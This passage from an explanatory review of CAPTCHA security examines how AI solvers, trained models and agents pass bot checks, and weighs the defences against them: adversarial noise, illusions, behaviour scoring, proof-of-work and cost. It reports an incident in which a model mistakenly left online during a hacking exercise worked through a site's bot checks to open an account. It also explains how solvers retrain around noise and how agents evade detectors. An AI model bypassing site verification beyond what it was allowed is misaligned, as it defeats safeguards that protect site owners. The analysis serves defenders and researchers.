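| After imitating solutions | 70.5% |
| After practising with rewards | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, without this training | 69.2% |
| Two people | 94.1% |

The jump from 11.4% to 70.5% overstates how much the model learned about the puzzles, because much of what it learned was to press the submit button. Before training, it submitted an answer in only about a fifth of its attempts, and it passed 56.6% of the time on the four kinds of puzzle that submit automatically but no more than 0.5% of the time on any of the other 16.

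The success gap is also smaller than the 22 points between CaptchaAgent and people, because different programs were good at different puzzles. GPT-5.4 passed 88.5% of the puzzles that required placing a dot precisely, while CaptchaAgent passed 20.1%. An attacker who used the best program for each kind of puzzle would pass about 80% overall, about 14 points below people.

Most of that gap comes from a few kinds of puzzle. People passed 83% of the dice puzzles and the best program passed 22.5%, though CaptchaMind passed 72.5% in its own test. People also passed nearly all the sliding puzzles, compared with 43.9% for the best program, but more specialised training can greatly improve programs' results on these. *Attacking Slide Puzzle CAPTCHAs Based on Time and Space Generative Adversarial Networks* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported that trained solvers passed over 90% of sliding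 puzzles from six commercial services. Halligan, a general solver, had passed only 16% on one of these services.

### What carries over to new puzzles

Both groups also tested their solvers on puzzles that other people had designed.

| Test puzzles | CaptchaMind | CaptchaAgent |
|---|---|---|
| New puzzles from the same generator | 82.9% | 71.7% |
| Familiar kinds with different pictures and layouts | 66.2% | 51.0% |
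| Kinds absent from training | No score given | 20.0% |

New puzzles from the same generator provide little protection, because the solver has learned how that generator works. CaptchaAgent's score may be slightly too high, since at least six of the 20 kinds of puzzle used some of the same source pictures in training and testing. A new style lowered each solver's score by roughly 20 points, but both still passed at least half the time.

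The 20.0% was measured on 2,600 puzzles of 26 kinds, based on designs from real websites. The same model passed 0.9% of them before training, so some of what it learned carried over. Part of the gain again came from submitting answers more often. The trained model passed 70% of the puzzles of one kind that involved reading text, but less than 10% on each of ten other kinds.

Even those low rates may be enough for an attacker. CaptchaAgent met Bursztein and colleagues' 1% threshold on 24 of the 26 kinds, passing at least one puzzle in 100. One pass in 100 could be luck, but it had at least three passes on 21 of those 24 kinds.

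Wang and colleagues claim that CaptchaMind also generalizes to unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. They describe leaving one kind out of its training but don't report its results on that kind.

### A solver that labels its own pictures

Until recently, a person had to label new examples when a trained solver failed on something unfamiliar. The solver in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* gets these labels from a vision-language model. A fast detector processes each photograph first, and the photograph goes to the slower model if the detector's confidence is low. On photographs of 16 kinds of object, the detector alone was right 75.5% of the time and the vision-language model 80.5%. Together they reached 85.4%, and the detector handled 70% of the photographs by itself.

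The vision-language model's answers then become labels for retraining the detector. After training on ten photographs of taxis, about as many as two puzzles would provide, the detector recognized 96% of new ones. It recognized only 48% of boats after five examples, probably because a yacht and a rowing boat look very different. Training on boats also reduced its accuracy on familiar objects from 83.1% to 65.9%. These tests used very few photographs, but they suggest that adding a new object to a picture grid may protect the site for only a few puzzles.

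### Noise computed to mislead a network

Ordinary distortion hinders people as well as programs. In the 2014 test in which Google's network read 99.8% of the hardest distorted text, people read only 33%, according to *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2023). Designers therefore became interested in adversarial noise, small changes to a picture that mislead a neural network but that people hardly notice. In a well-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the noise is added, though people still see a panda.

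To make this noise, a program calculates how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then adjusts every pixel's brightness slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this several times. The tests in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector's accuracy fell from 83.1% to zero. The accuracy of the vision-language model, which the noise wasn't designed for, fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%.

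A simple calculation helps explain the difference. Suppose *g*ᵢ is how much the first network's error rises when colour value *i* increases by one. Moving every value by a small amount ε in the harmful direction raises the error by about

ε(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*ₙ|).

All the terms are positive, so many tiny effects add up to a large one. A second network has different sensitivities, so the same changes raise its error at some pixels and lower it at others. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values. If they all matter equally, and each change adds one unit of error in the first network, the total is about 150,000 units. In a completely unrelated network, the effects mostly cancel, typically leaving a change of a few hundred units, up or down.

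Real networks are somewhat related, since they learn to recognize the same objects. Noise sometimes transfers between networks, and Xu and colleagues describe one proposed explanation, which is that different networks rely on similar regions of a picture.

Designers can also use stronger noise. In their work on adversarial CAPTCHAs, Shi and colleagues argued that the noise can be visible as long as people can tolerate it. Stronger noise is easier for designers to find and harder for a solver to remove by smoothing the picture, but it brings back the problem of how much distortion people will accept.

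### A simulated year of countermeasures

A solver can learn to resist noise by training on correctly labelled noisy pictures. In 2023, Xu and colleagues expected this to be expensive because people would have to label the pictures. A vision-language model that the noise barely affects can now label them instead.

With about 1,800 noisy pictures labelled this way, roughly what 200 puzzles would supply, the detector recovered from zero to 57.0%. With about 10,800, it reached 65.0%, compared with 71.0% when all the labels were correct. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83% to 73%.

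*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* then simulated a year in which the site made new noise every month and the solver retrained each time. The simulated site had access to the original detector, its training data and the solver's retraining method, so it could build its own copy of the detector and compute noise against that copy.

| Detector's training | Average accuracy before each month's retraining | After retraining |
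|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, in an order the site could copy | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| Correct labels, in a different order | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Vision-language model's labels, in an order the site could copy | 58.2% | 62.3% |

The vision-language model labelled only about 70% of the noisy training pictures correctly, but its mistakes seem to have helped the detector resist the next month's noise. They made the detector different from the site's copy, so noise that worked on the copy worked less well on the detector itself. The match with the site's copy was 0.42 for the first detector in the table and 0.02 for the third, on a scale where 1 means that two networks' errors respond to pixel changes in the same way and 0 means that the responses are unrelated.

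The solver recovered every month, but the detector never got back to 83%. If errors were independent, the detector's chance of labelling all nine pictures correctly would fall from about 19% at 83% accuracy to about 1.4% at 62%. Real grids are easier than this calculation suggests, but monthly noise could still slow an attacker who relied on the detector alone.

An attacker who also used the vision-language model would lose less, since that model's accuracy stayed at about 75%. In the simulation, the site's operator didn't know about this model and never aimed noise at it. A real operator could try, because the model is freely available, but the attacker could switch to another model whenever the noise started to work.

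### Illusions, letter pictures and overlapping voices

Other designers look for things that people perceive easily and models in general tend to miss. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses optical illusions. For example, a picture might show a forest whose light and dark patches form a large apple. A person may notice the apple at once, while a model describes the trees. The visitor chooses a description from several options, some of them designed to attract models.

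In their tests, 86.95% of people passed on the first attempt, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, failed every time. Judging by the percentages, only 23 people took part and 20 passed, so the true human pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 97%. Random guessing would sometimes have been right, so the misleading options must have consistently drawn the models to wrong answers. An attacker could train a solver to avoid those options.

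*NGCAPTCHA* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, December 2025) turned the idea into a picture grid. The visitor's computer first does a short calculation, which adds computation to each attempt, and the visitor then picks the two or three correct illusions out of six pictures. GPT-5.1 and two older GPT models scored 0%. All ten people tested passed on their first try, usually within five seconds, but with so few people the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

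A more basic problem is that a program guessing at random would pass about 2.9% of the time, because there are 35 possible answers (15 ways to choose two pictures from six and 20 ways to choose three). Attackers could also copy and label the stored collection that the pictures come from, as they could with Asirra.

*Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, April 2026) tested two more designs. One used ASCII art, in which rows of keyboard characters form much larger letters. A person ignores the small characters and reads the large ones. A language model receives the rows as one long sequence, so it can easily fail to register which characters are above one another. A model that receives a picture may respond mainly to the edges of the small characters and miss the overall shape.

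The puzzles contained seven to 15 random letters and digits. No model solved any of them when given the characters as text. When given pictures, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, solved 0.16%. Its answers were about 55% similar to the correct ones, so it was recognizing some of the letters. Chong relied on informal evidence that people find the puzzles easy and didn't measure how often they pass.

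ASCII art probably wouldn't remain hard for long. The generator takes about 0.011 seconds to make a puzzle, so it could produce 110,000 labelled examples in about 20 minutes. It uses only about 50 fonts and doesn't bend the letters. A simple program could store every letter and digit in every font, about 3,100 shapes, and compare them with the puzzle, at least in fonts where the letters don't run together. Chong expects trained models to solve these puzzles eventually and found no convincing reason for them to be fundamentally hard.

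The other design relied on people's ability to follow one voice among several. A synthetic voice read a question while two others talked more quietly, and the visitor picked one of five written answers.

| Model | Clear voice | Café noise | Overlapping voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 75% | 50% | 48% |
| VoxTral Small | 73% | 31% | 40% |
| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 27% |

Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, so the overlapping voices removed about half of Gemini's advantage over guessing. But Gemini's 48% is still far too high for a CAPTCHA, and Chong again gives no human pass rate to compare it with. People listening in a second language would probably do worse than native speakers.

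Another weakness is that the questions and answers come from a public collection, so a program might be able to find the question by looking up the five written answers, without listening to the recording. Chong considers audio the better long-term prospect because engineers have struggled for decades to separate voices from noise. But a generator that mixes its own recordings has a record of what each voice said, so it also provides labelled examples for training solvers.

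### How much time renewal buys

Many defenders accept that each puzzle will eventually fail and plan to replace it. Ding and colleagues want varied illusions that sites update regularly, and Guo and colleagues recommend changing the backgrounds of sliding puzzles. Liu and colleagues follow the same approach on a larger scale, with 27 new kinds of puzzle.

Critics argue that this can only delay the problem. Chong concludes from earlier research that AI models will inevitably learn any task that people can label at scale. The earlier example of factoring large numbers shows that this claim is too strong as a general rule. The claim is more convincing for CAPTCHAs, because the patterns that let people recognize an answer can usually help a network too.

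A fixed kind of puzzle therefore gets weaker over time, even if the site never repeats a picture. Each new puzzle gives attackers another example, and they can keep using what the solver has learned. The second stage of CaptchaMind's training took 20 hours on 16 graphics processors. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, this cost $640, or $80 for each of the eight kinds of puzzle. If a fake account is worth one cent, the attacker recovers $80 after 8,000 accounts. These figures leave out the first stage of training and the work of building the solver, which probably cost much more, but a later solver can reuse most of that work.

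A new kind of puzzle may resist solvers for longer, because the attacker has to notice the change, collect or imitate examples, and retrain. The defender can also test many puzzles and release only those that current solvers fail. But the defender has to check that people can solve each new puzzle, and can't test it on solvers that attackers keep private.

Attackers may not need to retrain their solvers. Gemini 3.5 Flash came within 2.5 points of CaptchaAgent without training on Zhang and colleagues' puzzles. A site that relies on renewing its puzzles therefore needs new ones that defeat the latest general-purpose models as well as solvers built for that site's puzzles.

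## What cost, time and behaviour still reveal on real websites

A solver that finds the right answer can still fail on a live site, because it must also submit the answer before the puzzle expires and from a browser session that the site trusts. Two widely shared reports from September 2026 seem to contradict each other, partly because only one involved a live check.

The first concerned Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It was mistakenly left connected to the internet during a hacking exercise and tried to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Anthropic published the 1,022-page transcript. The model spent hundreds of those pages on bot checks, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026).

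In an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), an AI model correctly read a five-character text CAPTCHA but had much more trouble with hCaptcha's pictures, which asked for the animal that didn't belong. The model spent a long time comparing two nearly identical crocodiles, did the same with frogs, and looked for the outline of a cat among gorillas. It also failed to notice that the puzzle had opened in a new window.

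The site kept rejecting the model even after it had learned to solve the pictures, because it took too long to answer. It reasoned for more than two minutes, and by then its security token, a temporary code for that attempt, had expired. The model took about 150 pages to work this out, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026). It got through once it answered faster.

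The bot eventually passed, but Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, described it as stumped, and Schneier's post doesn't mention that it passed.

One transcript can't give a pass rate, because it covers one model on a few sites and mixes wrong answers with right answers that arrived too late. Anthropic also cautions that models don't always put everything they are thinking into words, so the written reasoning may not explain every failure. But the transcript does show that a time limit can stop a model that is able to solve the puzzle, and that a persistent agent may still get through. Hundreds of pages of reasoning would be far too expensive for someone who wants 10,000 email accounts, but perhaps not for someone who needs one valuable account.

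The second report concerned GPT-6 Astra and *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal with 48 levels of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. Lausson (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer said the model had finished every level. *ChatGPT Astra прошла CAPTCHA* describes the model clicking and dragging its way through the game, whose levels included picking out AI-generated faces, deliberately choosing wrong answers and scoring at least 85% in a rhythm game.

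Schneier noted that none of the reports he had read were official. The reports also leave out how many attempts the model needed. One of Schneier's commenters found help for the game online, so the model may have learned some solutions in training. Another commenter couldn't get past level 4, the vegetable level, so some levels are hard for people too. The game doesn't protect anything, so there is little reason to check who is playing.

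Repeated runs against live puzzles are firmer evidence. In November 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed Google's reCAPTCHA v2 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. In September 2026, free models passed 92.6% of Sivakorn and Gottlieb's live sessions. They were also so fast that the time limit that stopped Mythos 5 would hardly affect them.

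### A model that overruled a correct answer

An attacker can also have an ordinary program do part of the work. Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) tried this in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, using ten examples each of three kinds of puzzle from hidden websites. In one kind, the visitor turns a circular piece of a photograph until it lines up with the picture around it. The piece has eight possible positions, so a random guess is right 12.5% of the time.

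An image-processing script solved all ten puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. AI models were then tested in three ways: they were asked for the angle, shown all eight rotated pictures and asked to pick the right one, and given the script's answer.

| Model | Asked for the angle | Shown eight pictures | Given the script's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 10% | 60% | 100% |
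| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4o and Grok returned the script's answer unchanged. Gemini, which performed best of the three without the script, sometimes rejected it. In one puzzle the pieces lined up best at 129 degrees, but the site accepted only multiples of 45, so the script correctly proposed 135. Gemini detected the slight misalignment and chose 315 degrees instead, which turned the picture upside down. When the researchers gave Gemini the exact angles, it accepted them all.

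Gemini therefore misjudged what the site would accept. Pogorelec (2026), in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, emphasized the 20 points Gemini lost compared with the script. With ten puzzles, that is a difference of two puzzles, and Gemini still did slightly better with the script than without it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its low scores don't show how well current models would do.

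Grok had a similar problem with a grid of nine pictures, in which the visitor picks the squares that contain insects. Without its reasoning mode, it usually found the insects but often gave the wrong square numbers, and it passed 10% of the time. With reasoning, it passed 90% of the time.

Many visitors to these hidden sites turn off JavaScript, the code that websites run in the browser, because it can be used to track them. As Pogorelec points out, this means the sites can't record mouse movements or click timing. They have to rely almost entirely on the puzzle, and a short script can solve the rotation puzzle.

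### How quickly and accurately people answer

People have trouble with live CAPTCHAs too. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), 1,400 paid participants solved 14,000 of them. The researchers compared the results with the best figures they could find for programs, which came from other papers that used different sets of puzzles.

| Type | People's time | People's accuracy | Program's time | Program's accuracy |
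|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | No figure | 5.3 s | 96% |
| Arkose rotation games | 18–42 s | No figure | No figure | No figure |

For distorted text, the accuracy figure measures how often the three people shown each picture gave matching answers. Ignoring capitalisation raised agreement to between 73% and 93%.

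On these figures, programs had already overtaken people at solving the puzzles by 2023. Their success rate was about 4 percentage points higher on Google's picture puzzles and 17 to 27 points higher on hCaptcha's. A site that turned away everyone who failed the first puzzle would have turned away a larger share of people than of programs.

In a follow-up study of abandonment, 174 of the 574 people who started (30%) gave up before finishing. They had ten CAPTCHAs to solve, so the share who would abandon a single one is probably lower. But they were also being paid, so unpaid shoppers may be more likely to give up. If 30% of visitors left and 81% of the rest passed, only 57% of all visitors would get through at the first attempt.

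People took 27% longer on average when the CAPTCHA was part of creating an account than when they had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Laboratory tests may therefore make people look faster than they are on real sites. Solving time also rose by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would take only about 3.6 seconds longer than a 30-year-old. But only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or older, and all of them were comfortable enough online to do paid work there.

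A two-minute limit would shut out few of these people. A ten-second limit would shut out many of them and still let a fast program through. Time limits therefore work only against solvers that are slower than people, such as a large model that reasons at length about every picture.

United Nations University describes a sign-up form whose owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection, after which the share of visitors who signed up rose from 48% to 64%. This is only one form, and some of the extra sign-ups could have come from programs, but the increase helps explain why many sites would prefer not to show a puzzle.

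### What sites check besides the answer

When a visitor ticks the box in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the system also analyses how they use the mouse, according to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, shows no puzzle. It gives the site a score for each visitor, and the site decides how to use it. Google says the score draws on mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history, according to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*.

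A website can also detect a program from its browser, which may report inconsistent settings or have no history of ordinary use. That is probably why Plesner and colleagues' program got through sooner with a real person's browsing history, although the history didn't make it better at recognizing objects such as buses.

Behaviour can separate people from programs that give the same answer. Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy argue in *CAPTCHAs remain viable for detecting AI agents by exploiting process differences* that AI agents reach their answers in measurably different ways from people. On the sliding puzzle in *HLL*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always found the right position but usually failed once the test also checked its movements.

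These checks also wrongly flag people. In a study by Searles and colleagues, Google's reCAPTCHA v2 let 85% of participants through with just a click on the easy setting and 71% on the strict one. The rest, presumably also people, had to solve picture puzzles.

Suppose a score flags 90% of agents and 5% of people, and 100 of a site's 1,000 visitors are agents. It flags 90 agents and 45 people, so a third of the flagged visitors are people. If the site blocked every flagged visitor, it would turn away 45 people. If it shows them a puzzle instead, most of the 45 people can continue, but so can any agent that solves the puzzle.

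Roundtable, which sells a rival detector called Proof of Human, found that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect Operator, OpenAI's AI agent. In October 2026, Roundtable published a later comparison of several detectors, including its own, with 20 runs for each pairing of agent and detector. hCaptcha missed most of the agents, as did Turnstile, a Cloudflare check that usually runs in the background. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged between 72% and 100% of agent runs, but none from a browser disguised as an ordinary person's.

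The vendor had a commercial reason to choose tests that its competitors would fail, and the sample was small. Zero detections in 20 runs is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. Still, the results for reCAPTCHA v3 suggest that it detected signs of automation in the browser more than behaviour an agent can't avoid. Even a detector that flags 72% of runs lets 28% through, which is a high rate for an attacker who can try again.

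Behaviour scoring also lacks the openness that von Ahn and colleagues wanted. A score is easier to fool if attackers know what it measures, because they can train a program to imitate people on those measures.

Detecting an agent also doesn't show that someone is using it to do harm. The company Anon argues that CAPTCHAs now stop legitimate agents acting for paying customers, because those agents, unlike spammers' programs, don't use solving services.

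### Making the visitor's computer do some work

Proof-of-work requires the visitor's device to do a short calculation before the site responds. In the system by Ding and colleagues, the server sends a random string. The device adds a number to it and runs the combined string through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of digits that looks random. The device tries one number after another until the hash starts with four zeros in hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen digits. Each try has a 1 in 16^4 chance of success, so this takes about 65,536 tries on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation.

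Unlike most puzzles in this field, this one is hard to reverse. But the browser solves it for the person in one or two seconds, and a program's computer can do the same. In AGI Friday's *Claude Cooks*, an AI agent that met such a check on a live site did the calculation itself.

Unlike CAPTCHAs, proof-of-work also has adjustable difficulty. Requiring a fifth zero multiplies the work by 16, but it makes an ordinary visitor wait 16 to 32 seconds. An attacker doesn't have to use a phone browser. Solving 100,000 of the easier four-zero puzzles takes about 6.6 billion hashes, and a modern graphics processor can compute billions of hashes per second.

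### A puzzle as a price

A puzzle that programs can solve may still be useful if it makes abuse too expensive. hCaptcha (2026), defending its own product, argues that CAPTCHAs raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks. Wang and colleagues found that each success by a model took much more time and money on harder kinds of puzzle.

If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *r*, a pass costs *c*/*r* on average. An attacker will choose the cheapest solver available, so the price the puzzle charges is

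*P* = min(*c*₁/*r*₁, *c*₂/*r*₂, …),

with one term for each solver. The figures below use results from Google's picture puzzles. For the free models, they assume one second on a computer that costs five cents an hour.

| Solver | Cost per attempt | Pass rate | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | 15 cents | 95.5% | 16 cents |
| Paid human workers, 2016 | 0.2 cents | 46% | 0.43 cents |
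| Free models on a laptop, 2026 | 0.0014 cents | 58% | 0.0024 cents |

Claude is the most accurate solver in the table and by far the most expensive. If it were the only solver, the puzzle would deter anyone who wanted accounts worth less than 16 cents. But an attacker can hire people for a small fraction of that. Anon gives a price of 0.1 cents per puzzle, and Ding and colleagues give 0.05. Human workers therefore put a ceiling on *P*, however badly programs do, and making the puzzle harder for Claude wouldn't raise the price.

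The free models now solve this kind of puzzle for far less than that ceiling. The table leaves out other expenses, such as internet addresses that a site hasn't blocked, which may now cost an attacker more than the answers. Proof-of-work would add 0.0014 to 0.0028 cents at the same computing price. That might discourage someone posting millions of nearly worthless comments, but creating an account worth one cent would still be very profitable.

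A 20-second puzzle also costs a visitor about 8 cents if their time is worth $15 an hour, which is 80 times what Anon says a solving service charges. A designer can raise the most an attacker would have to pay per puzzle by making it take longer, since workers would presumably charge more, but every visitor would also spend longer on it.

Making a CAPTCHA expensive to pass is different from making it one-way. A one-way puzzle is supposed to defeat programs because nobody knows how to write one that solves it. A price works only while a pass costs more than it is worth to the attacker, and it can fall because computers or labour get cheaper, even if solvers don't improve. In 2003, distorted text was hard for programs to read, but attackers could still pay people to solve it. Proof-of-work requires computation for every attempt, but it creates no success gap between people and programs, because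 a person's computer and an attacker's computer do the same calculation.
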